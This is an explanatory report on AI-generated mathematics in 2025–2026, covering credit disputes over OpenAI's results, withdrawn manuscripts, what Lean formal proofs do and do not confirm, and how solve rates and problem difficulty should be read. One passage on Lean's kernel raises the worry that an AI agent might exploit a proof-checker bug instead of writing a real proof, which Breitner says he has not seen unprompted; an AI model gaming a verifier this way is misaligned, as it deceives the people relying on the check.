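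Later teams took more care. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price looked for an earlier proof before anyone accepted their solution to problem 728. In January, the team led by Google DeepMind reported its nine forgotten solutions separately from its four new ones. There is therefore a large risk that a correct solution to a neglected problem is not new, but the risk is tiny for famous problems, since mathematicians would hardly have forgotten a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

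### Complaints about credit

OpenAI's ten August results came with Lean proofs, and the complaints were about where the ideas came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases.

OpenAI's proof of a new limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions depends on an argument that OpenAI presented as its own. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published that argument in 2016. Miller said that the company was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way", and that this pointed to research misconduct.

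The other case is the non-sofic group, the first known group that cannot be approximated by permutations of finite sets. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned when he heard of the result. After he read the proof as he would a human one, he and his colleagues found it less novel than it had seemed. Its key step combines ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

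Miller and Fournier-Facio disagree about how this happened. Miller believes the omission was deliberate. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper, and he blames a publicity department that "does not care about being 100 percent accurate". The missing citation to Miller's paper doesn't establish which of them is right about the motive. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results, meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper.

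OpenAI also changed its press release, in which it had originally written that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". To a forecaster, this suggests that experts had been stuck for ten years and that the model found a way forward. Fournier-Facio argues that the papers of 2016 and 2019 show otherwise, at least for non-sofic groups. The model still had to connect the ideas in the two papers, which no human had done, but combining two recent ideas is a smaller step than reviving a stalled field.

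Two of the ten results have drawn complaints, but the other eight may have similar problems, because the two were among the most exciting and experts probably read them first. An audit posted on the preprint server arXiv also found a reversed condition among the ten and repaired it. A Lean proof can't prevent a mismatch between a paper and its code, because Lean's kernel checks only the code.

The September dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result is harder to resolve from outside, though the theorem holds regardless of the outcome. Anyone can compare the arguments with those in a 2016 paper, but only OpenAI has records of what its staff knew about Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work, and when. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September. Axios also asks whether researchers can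 safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

### The October manuscripts

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, it warned that they were "at different stages of verification" (*OpenAI Math Collection*). Less than a day later, it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three failures to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium Prize Problem.

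OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated reference. OpenAI added citations to another 13 manuscripts. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI tries to correct mistakes promptly, withdraws a paper if it can't be fixed, and sees this as an iterative process, as with any research manuscript.

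The withdrawals make up 0.4% of the release, the revisions 1.9% and the new citations 1.8%. Five weeks later, on 12 November, there were still three withdrawals.

All of these figures are lower bounds, since a mistake enters the log only after someone finds it. Suppose that 5% of the manuscripts, or 36, contain a fatal error. If specialists had carefully read one manuscript in ten, we would expect them to have found about four of these errors, so three withdrawals would be unsurprising. If they had read every manuscript with equal care, the same three withdrawals would suggest a true rate close to 0.4%. To estimate the error rate, a reader would need to know how many manuscripts people have checked as well as how many mistakes they have found.

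One mistake invalidated three papers, which adds to the uncertainty. The three failures count as only one independent event, and one event is a poor basis for estimating a rate. When papers in a collection build on each other, the next mistake might affect one paper or twenty.

It's also unclear how many people will read the papers. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected that nobody had asked for this work. The group described the release of more than 700 files at once as a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Tao reposted its statement. If many specialists followed that advice, the correction log would stay short because few people were looking for errors. But finding a mistake in one of the more famous results would bring some renown, so those papers are likely to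 get careful readers.

Lean can replace some of this reading, but only for the manuscripts that have a formal proof. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard puts the share with some Lean code at around 45%. Other counts put it at 42%. The difference is about 20 of 722 papers, small enough to come from counting on different days or from different ways of counting papers that share code.

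Both figures overstate how much Lean has confirmed, because "some Lean code" can mean a proof of a minor step. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. His example is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The Lean code proves only a corollary, though Buzzard considers even that impressive. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalizations were incomplete. That leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. If each comes from a different paper, those papers make up 35% of the release.

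### What a Lean certificate settles

Buzzard's post is a set of four questions to ask about any formal proof, particularly one written by an AI. He stressed that nobody had yet answered all four for many of the October manuscripts, though he had no reason to expect that any would fail. Eight days later, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community asked the same four questions about it.

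It is surprisingly easy to write a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. His version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would reject any attempted proof. But a mistake that made the statement easier than the real problem could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

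A person who knows Lean can spot such a slip in two lines, but some statements are much longer. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those for the most irregular groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition in the list were wrong, the theorem would probably be false and no proof would exist.

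The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described in a refereed article sixteen months before the proof. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out, Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit his proof. In ordinary notation it reads:

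If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have always excluded. The statement also excludes 1, because the zeta function has no finite value there but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

**Does the code compile?** The code compiles if Lean can process every file without an error. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, asks authors to publish a complete project that fixes the versions of Lean and any libraries, so that others can compile it too. Compiling a long proof takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, it asked Buzzard to look at the proof, and his machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a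 machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it day and night at one line per second would take more than six months. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities report that everyone who did so obtained the same exported proof, a plain file containing every logical step.

**Does the code prove that statement?** A Lean project can compile without proving the intended statement. It might use an altered definition of the zeta function, or mark a gap with the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof. It might also add an axiom, a statement that Lean treats as true, and that axiom could be the Riemann hypothesis itself.

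An author's report that the code compiles and contains no "sorry" isn't enough to confirm a result. Logan (2025) posted a project with both properties on a Lean forum in April 2025, described it as a formalization of the Riemann hypothesis, and invited people to test or break it. Mathematicians continued to treat the hypothesis as open for another nineteen months.

For Alpöge's proof, the community wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports nothing but Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and both found a match. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the axioms and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard ones, which express principles that ordinary mathematics uses all the time. The first makes two statements equal if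 each implies the other. The second lets one choose an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets one treat related objects as a single object, as when ½ and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

By contrast, the kernel would accept the shorter Lean version of the unit distance proof even if one of the two older theorems it relies on were wrong.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can itself have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that for years people found very few serious ones. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a proof. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to, and he dismisses the apparent examples as publicity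 stunts.

The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A stronger protection has also been available since the summer. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that this kernel can never accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) cautions in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche into a running program might still contain bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in Rust, called con-ron, which relies on different software.

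In Sutherland's first results, published on the evening of the announcement, a kernel called nanoda accepted the Riemann proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time gave no verdict because they couldn't handle one type of definition that the proof uses. Lean's official kernel was still running. It had finished by the next day, and the two communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

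Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, Claude wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Relying on those parts alone would be worrying, but nanoda and the official kernel don't come from Claude, and the official kernel has checked con-leche's own correctness proof. A false proof would have to pass all of these programs. Sutherland also published the files so that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

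The Riemann proof's one remaining assumption is that the rules of ordinary set theory don't contradict each other. If they did, the proof would be unreliable, as would much of modern mathematics.

A Lean certificate doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof, and Cornelißen noted on 22 November that nobody yet did. It also doesn't show who had an idea first, whether Alessandro Maria Masullo's earlier draft also contains a valid proof, or how much of the work Alpöge did himself. Larger proofs may also receive fewer independent checks. De Moura, who created Lean, mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale to that size.

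### How often human mathematicians are wrong

It is hard to say whether a failure rate of 0.4%, or 5%, is high, because nobody has properly measured the rate for human mathematicians. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collects examples from several centuries but finds little beyond anecdotes about how often published proofs are wrong.

The estimates in the essay differ widely. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematical papers, is supposed to have said that most of the new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were plain wrong. Another mathematician guessed that far fewer than 1% of papers were so badly flawed. Part of the difference may come from what each of them counted as wrong. Boas might have counted a proof with a hole that an expert could fill in an afternoon, and the other mathematician might not have.

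Gwern's main observation is that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions. When German publishers prepared the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, they found so many mistakes that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. According to the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, she could repair all the papers but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a famous claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The 14 revised manuscripts from October, some with repaired proofs, seem to fit the same pattern. The three withdrawn manuscripts are like Hilbert's exception, at least until someone finds another way to prove their results.

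With famous problems, the human record is much worse. By one estimate that Gwern quotes, people were still posting three to five false proofs of the Jacobian conjecture on arXiv each year. Distinguished mathematicians made mistakes with it too. In the 1950s Claude Chevalley reviewed a false proof and thought it was correct. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin exposed a flaw in all the proofs known at the time by constructing a non-polynomial rule that met the conjecture's condition but couldn't be undone. These attempts concerned rules with two variables, a case that the July 2026 counterexample doesn't settle.

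The Riemann hypothesis has a similar history. Kumar Eswaran claimed a proof in 2016, and a committee of Indian experts endorsed it after an open review that began in 2020. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, suggested that Lean users might verify it, but the mathematician Patrick Massot replied that there was nothing to check because people had known about the error for years. Before November 2026, people who heard of a proof of the hypothesis were almost always right to assume it was wrong. Alpöge's announcement was different because he released code that strangers could check the same day.

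Even a leading mathematician can be unsure of his own work. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, publicly asked for help checking one of his proofs in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Johan Commelin, who was considering the job, thought it might take a year or more and feared that others would be unimpressed because "Peter proved it". By summer 2021 Lean had confirmed the key theorem that Scholze doubted, and in July 2022 it confirmed the full proof.

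None of this gives a fair comparison with AI. A human author usually spends weeks or months on a paper before showing it to anyone, and referees read it before a journal publishes it. OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts at once and described them as unfinished. In that respect they resemble human first drafts, which presumably contain many more mistakes than published papers.

The time available for finding errors also differs. Readers took more than 250 years to notice that one of Isaac Newton's two proofs of a result in probability was completely wrong. The October manuscripts have been public for two months. A withdrawal rate after one day, or even after five weeks, can't be compared with the share of human papers found to be wrong over decades.

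Failed proofs of famous problems don't make a good comparison either. Many came from amateurs who published anything that looked promising, whereas an AI company can discard its models' bad attempts and announce only the one that Lean accepts. If companies had to announce their models' first answers to such problems, their record might look as bad as the human one. Scholze's proof also took more than a year and a half to confirm in full because people first had to write it in Lean, while Alpöge's was already in Lean and only needed to be checked.

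### Rates with and without Lean

The October release offers the best available comparison because it is the only large collection that contains both kinds of result. The paper counts below assume that 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code.

| October manuscripts | Papers | Withdrawn by 12 November | Not withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| With some Lean code | About 325 | 0 | 100% |
| Without Lean code | About 397 | 3 | 99.2% |

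The difference is in the expected direction, but it proves little by itself. The three withdrawn papers share one mistake, and if that mistake had occurred in a different group of papers, the difference might have been reversed. Even if specialists had carefully examined all 325 papers with code and found no errors, a true error rate of nearly 1% would still be plausible. The formal check is the main reason to trust the formalized results. If a theorem passes Buzzard's four tests, a forecaster can take its correctness as settled.

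The main weakness of formalized results is that the code may not prove what was announced. Of the 290 October theorems that come with code, at most about 252, or 87%, have a formal statement of the main result. The other 38 should count as unformalized, because Lean has confirmed a different statement. Results that companies announced one at a time or in small groups did better. Seventeen results in the first table had a Lean proof of their central claim when they appeared, and all seventeen stand, although the later complaints show that two drew more on earlier papers than OpenAI had acknowledged.

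For unformalized manuscripts, 99.2% is an upper limit on the confirmation rate. The example of 36 bad papers shows that 95% would fit the evidence about as well, and the rate could be lower still if few people have read the manuscripts. It is probably higher for a result like the unit distance proof, which nine mathematicians checked and then rewrote, than for an unread manuscript in a narrow field. OpenAI could narrow the range cheaply by paying specialists to check, say, 50 unformalized manuscripts chosen at random. If they found fatal errors in three, the best estimate of the share with fatal errors would be 6%.

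Even a correct Lean proof of a little-known Erdős problem may repeat a result from a forgotten paper. The January count of nine old solutions and four new ones is the best indication of how common that is.

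## How many problems were tried for each one solved?

Without the number of attempts, the announced solutions are, as Adamczewski and Bloom put it, "a numerator without a denominator". The count of solved problems can grow because models succeed more often or because companies try more problems.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 1% of them, or 10. If a better model solves 3% of the same list, the count triples to 30. The count also triples if the old model attempts 3,000 similar problems and still solves 1%, so the number solved doesn't by itself show which happened.

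The number of tries per problem matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each try, and the tries are independent, it will solve about 47% of the list with six tries at each problem. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model that fails to solve a problem once will probably fail again. Still, two companies could report 10% and 40% for the same model on the same list if only one allowed repeated tries.

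### Trials that disclose the attempts

In 2025 the computer scientist Václav Rozhoň gave GPT-5 about 50 mathematical questions, with at most some generic instructions. He got "a few" results that he considered nontrivial and published two. One was about covering the plane with polygonal tiles. A recent paper had proved that any such tiling splits into finitely many pieces that each repeat regularly. GPT-5 found a tiling that does not repeat as a whole, so the theorem can't be strengthened in the obvious way. The other question, from the problem booklet of a combinatorics retreat, was whether a theorem about pairs of functions holds unchanged for larger collections. GPT-5 constructed a counterexample.

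Two solutions out of 50 is a solve rate of 4%, and "a few" might mean 6% or 8%. But Rozhoň warned that these questions could barely be called open problems. Nobody had stated them as conjectures in a refereed article, and he was certain that the people who had wondered about them could have found the answers with more time.

The Erdős solutions that the team led by Google DeepMind reported in January came from a trial on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. The team used Aletheia, an agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. An AI system screened the answers, and human experts evaluated those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, reports that this process produced answers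 to 13 of the 700 problems. Five of the answers seemed to be new, and eight were already in the literature.

The system produced new solutions to five of the 700 problems, a solve rate of 0.7%. The January count of four new solutions, which the *Notes* also give, lowers the rate to 0.6%. The two counts probably differ because the answer to one problem turned out to be already in print. Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but that isn't a solve rate because, according to the survey, the 13 include answers that the system only located.

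The 700 is also uncertain, because the website's "open" labels are sometimes wrong. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, turned out to be a question from the test that China used in 2012 to select its Olympiad team. On the other hand, the human experts saw only answers that had passed the AI screening. If the screening rejected any correct proofs, the trial counted them as failures, and the true success rate was higher.

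A second Google DeepMind team avoided the screening problem by using Lean. Its agent searched for formal proofs of all 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean by then, and it settled nine of them (2.5%). These are the nine solutions reported in May, but Adamczewski and Bloom explain that they amount to fewer than nine solved problems because the volunteers had split some problems into parts and added variants of others. The nine statements come from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four. Of the other three, one is the problem about "density", one is still open because the agent settled only two of its three parts, and one is still open because the agent proved only a variant. Calculating a success rate per problem would require knowing how many problems the 353 statements cover.

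A formal search can also miss solutions. The agent may have a correct idea that depends on a standard theorem that isn't in Lean's main library, and it would then have to prove that theorem too. Its 2.5% solve rate therefore reflects its skill at formalization as well as mathematics.

The same team reported settling 44 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns. It had translated 492 of the encyclopedia's conjectures into Lean. If it attempted exactly those, it settled 8.9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. Adamczewski and Bloom call the significance of the encyclopedia's conjectures uncertain. A developer could make its success rate look more impressive by reporting only that list.

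### The October release

In its October release, OpenAI reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Because the total is approximate, the actual rate could be somewhat different. It would be 10.6% if the total were 3,500 and 8.3% if it were 4,500.

"Progress" includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed. Corrections are unlikely to change this rate much. If one in twenty of the full solutions turned out to be wrong, it would fall to 5.6%.

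| Trial | Tried | Solved | Solve rate | Tried per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on Rozhoň's questions (2025) | About 50 | At least 2 | At least 4% | At most 25 |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems (January 2026) | 700 | 5 | 0.7% | 140 |
| DeepMind's formal search on Erdős statements (May 2026) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | 39 |
| OpenAI's October release, any progress | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | 11 |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% | 17 |

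The rates in the table don't form a trend, because each trial used different problems and a different procedure. GPT-5 is older than the Gemini agent and has a much higher rate, almost certainly because Rozhoň's questions were easier.

For most of the October results, attempts seem to have been fairly uniform. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The most famous result, the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was an exception. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it used far more computing. The 9.3% therefore mixes ordinary attempts with at least one special effort. OpenAI also gives an average amount of computing per result, but that average covers only the successes, and the failed attempts may have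 used more or less.

### Did the solve rate rise or fall?

Leech and colleagues note that the October rate is lower than the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. (This is separate from the 45% of October papers that came with Lean code.) For the earlier rate, they link to a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer, but their summary doesn't identify the problems it covers. Without that list, nobody can tell from the two rates whether OpenAI's models got better or worse.

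The mix of problems alone could explain the whole difference. A model that solves 50% of easier problems and 5% of harder ones would score 45.5% on a list where nine in ten problems are easier, but 9.5% on a list where nine in ten are harder. Repeated tries or a looser definition of "solved" could have a similar effect. Lists of open problems also get harder with use, because the problems that a model solves are no longer open. If a company runs each new model on the problems its last one failed to solve, the solve rate may fall even while the models improve.

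By contrast, the ten results of August may have come from a much larger number of attempted problems. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), repeated a rumor in *OpenAI, updated* that OpenAI had tried "something like 500" problems to get them. He didn't know how close his source was to OpenAI, but he found the number plausible. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated a success rate of about 2% and thought it made the announcement "a lot less shiny".

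The number of results rose about 37-fold between August and October, from 10 to 372. If the rumor is true, that growth is the product of a list of problems eight times as long and a success rate about 4.7 times as high, up from 2% to 9.3%. Trying more problems would then account for the larger part of the increase.

This calculation is fragile because OpenAI may not have released all its August solutions. The company called the results "a selection", and a reader of Calegari's blog had heard that it had plenty more it hadn't released. Calegari replied that he didn't know how those would affect the figure. If OpenAI had kept back 20 solutions of similar quality, its August rate would have been 30 out of 500, or 6%, about the same as the rate of full solutions in October, and the growth in full solutions would have come entirely from the longer list of problems.

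### What developers keep to themselves

OpenAI has not listed the more than 3,600 problems on which its model made no reported progress in October. With such a list, anyone with access to a newer model could test it on the same problems, and mathematicians could see whether the failures cluster in certain fields.

How the problems were chosen matters just as much. A company could collect every question from a set of published problem lists, or it could ask experts which problems looked solvable. The two methods might produce very different solve rates for the same model. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems in the October release, complained that OpenAI had not explained its selection or shared its failure rates. He wrote that this information should be required for "any serious scientific discussion of their tools". Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026)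 collected his comment with those of other mathematicians two days after the release. Wilton was only partly right about the failures, since OpenAI's total of about 4,000 implies an overall failure rate of about 91%, but his complaint about the selection is harder to answer.

OpenAI was more specific about its choice of problems in September. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of how the work began. On 1 September the company heard rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and "inspired by these rumors" it ran its model on all the open ones and "a few other high-impact problems". This settles part of the dispute with Tristan Buckmaster, because news about rivals did influence when OpenAI started and what it tried. It also lets us count most of the problems OpenAI tried. Six of the seven Millennium problems were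 open at the time, and OpenAI announced a solution to one of them.

OpenAI also published no prompts in August, though a prompt's wording can change the solve rate. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had found that a model does worse when it is told that a problem is unsolved. OpenAI did publish a document in which its model used unpublished reasoning records to reconstruct how each proof developed. In October it released the prompts and short summaries of the model's reasoning for ten proofs. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a term that normally means the full record.

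OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the October disclosures as a step toward "scientific transparency and openness". The company had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and drew on the group's public recommendations. For future releases, OpenAI promises better citations, clearer exposition and a better presentation of the results. It does not promise to report failed attempts, and it gives no reason for leaving them out. One plausible reason is that a list of failures would show competitors where the model is weak.

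Users of AI models also have failures that go unreported. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, recalled in his reaction to the October release that he had often tried one of the solved problems with ChatGPT, without success. Many other mathematicians have presumably done the same with their own favorite problems. When one of them announces a success with a public model, nobody knows how many attempts by other people came before it, and no company could supply the number.

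### Why a low solve rate can still be impressive

Leech and colleagues call OpenAI's October rate "insanely impressive", even though the model made no reported progress on nine problems out of ten. Their judgment depends on how difficult the problems were. The October model fully solved 5.9% of a list that included many problems specialists had failed to answer for decades. GPT-5 solved at least 4% of Rozhoň's questions in 2025, which looks like a similar rate, but a specialist could probably have answered those questions with more time.

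The model's success rate is better compared with the rate at which mathematicians solve the same problems than with 100%. Nobody has measured that rate for OpenAI's list. If mathematicians solved 1% of the problems a year, the model would have done about six years of the profession's work on them in a single pass, or about sixty years if the rate were 0.1%.

A model that solves one of six Millennium problems is extraordinarily strong, even though a student who answered one of six textbook exercises would seem weak. We learn little about the model's ability from its failures on the other five problems, because almost any mathematician, however good, would have failed on them too.

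Failures also do little harm when they are easy to recognize. If Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, a user who wants new theorems can ignore the 16 other attempts made for each full solution. Failures matter much more to someone forecasting whether AI will solve a particular problem. The 5.9% success rate is at best a rough starting point for that forecast, because the rate may be far higher in some fields than in others.

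Wu's reaction suggests that the solve rate on the best-known problems in his field was far above 9.3%. When he looked at the group theory section of the October release, he saw "almost all the major open problems in my field", though he noticed that the Whitehead conjecture was missing. He was reading a list of successes and didn't count the failures, but a specialist knows the main open problems of a field well enough to judge roughly how many are left.

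An outside list can serve the same purpose for mathematics as a whole. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include apparent proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important. If the ranking predates the release, this figure doesn't depend on how many problems OpenAI tried, because any of the 500 it never attempted count as unsolved. The model did about twice as well on these prominent problems as on OpenAI's own list. This may be because prominent problems have a larger literature, which gives a model more methods to combine.

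## How hard were the solved problems?

Mathematicians have no unit for the difficulty of an open problem, so forecasters use rough signs, all of which can mislead. These include the problem's age, its fame, how many people have tried it, how much experts care about it, and whether a solution seems to need new ideas.

### Age, fame and effort

On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers. He and Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user of the Erdős website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Google's Gemini found the answer to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* A problem may therefore have been marked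 "open" for years only because people neglected it.

A much younger problem can be harder. Henry Yuen left the full version of the quantum repetition theorem open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that he set GPT-5.5 to work on it about a month before OpenAI announced its proof, and that the model didn't get very far. GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that solved Erdős problem 728.

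A problem's fame is a poor guide to how much effort mathematicians have put into it. Most serious mathematicians would never have attempted the Riemann hypothesis because they thought it a waste of their time, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains. Riemann himself said in 1859 that he had put the search for a proof aside "after some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Fame is still some evidence of difficulty, since the many number theorists who worked on related problems would probably have noticed an easy proof.

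The unit distance problem got far more attention. Noga Alon of Princeton, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But most of them were trying to prove Erdős's conjecture. Timothy Gowers had spent a little time on the problem, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

According to Thomas Bloom, for a human to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to refute the conjecture, expect progress from generalizing Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know enough algebraic number theory to see that existing theorems could complete the proof. Very few people, if any, met all four conditions.

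Even a mathematician who tried the right approach had reason to give it up. Will Sawin explains that building the grid from any single larger number system, in the most natural way, gives exactly Erdős's old result. Nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The improvement appears only with an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of such a sequence, but it seemed "very scary" and he made no progress.

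Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who studied the AI's solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but that they had no particular reason to look. Nature reports that the people who had tried Erdős problem 1196 began by translating it into the language of probability, whereas GPT solved it in its original terms. If a hundred people get stuck in the same place, their failures are weaker evidence that the problem is hard than a few independent failures would be.

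### What experts think a problem is worth

Erdős offered cash prizes for solving some of his problems, including $300 in 1982 for settling the unit distance conjecture, which he had raised to $500 by 1995. Such prizes reflect importance as well as difficulty, and a problem can be hard without being especially important. Yuen fell in love with his problem as a graduate student and found it hard, but he doesn't consider it anywhere close to the most important in quantum information theory.

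People also tend to rate a problem as less difficult once they have seen the answer. On 16 April 2026 Bloom included the unit distance problem in a list of his top ten Erdős problems, and about a month later he was very surprised to learn that an AI had solved it. His surprise faded slightly when he heard that the solution was a counterexample, and further when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own construction. Tsimerman warned against this reaction, because it is tempting to call any finished proof obvious. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to ratings experts made before they saw a solution.

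### Why counts of Erdős problems mislead

Terence Tao warns that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty, which matters mainly when counting how many have been solved. Some withstood decades of effort by strong mathematicians, while others had barely been looked at, and a total gives both kinds the same weight.

By February 2026, a web page that Tao had started listed about 100 Erdős problems that AI tools had helped move into the "solved" column since October. That monthly rate was more than four times the rate in the twenty months to August 2025, when the website changed 111 problems from open to solved. But most of the AI help consisted of finding old solutions, and in many other cases a model combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. Scientific American knew of at least two problems for which a model had produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

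Some people made the opposite mistake of concluding that all the Erdős problems were trivial. Bloom wrote his top-ten list partly to correct this, because many of the problems have occupied mathematicians for decades and led to powerful new techniques. The count of solved problems doesn't reflect difficulty, since the unit distance conjecture added one to it, just as problem 728 had.

Erdős problems also suit AI better than most mathematics does. They come mainly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. They vary so much in difficulty that even a fairly weak model can solve a few. Bloom had gathered them from papers from across Erdős's career and worked out sensible readings of the ambiguous ones, so a company could run a model on the whole list. Andrew Sutherland of MIT adds that most are individual problems whose solutions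 need not have wider implications, which helps explain why specialists left so many of them alone.

Daniel Litt contrasts this with his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, where many people work on long programs rather than separate problems. A clever argument rarely settles a well-known question there without new theory. In May he thought AI had had minimal impact on the field, but he didn't expect that to last. OpenAI's October release included a solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a single procedure can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both in arithmetic geometry.

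### Counterexamples and general proofs

Gowers had some reason to be relieved in May that the unit distance result was a counterexample, because search is better suited to finding counterexamples than to finding general proofs. One success is enough, and a failed candidate wastes only the time spent on it. If each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a program that tries a thousand independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

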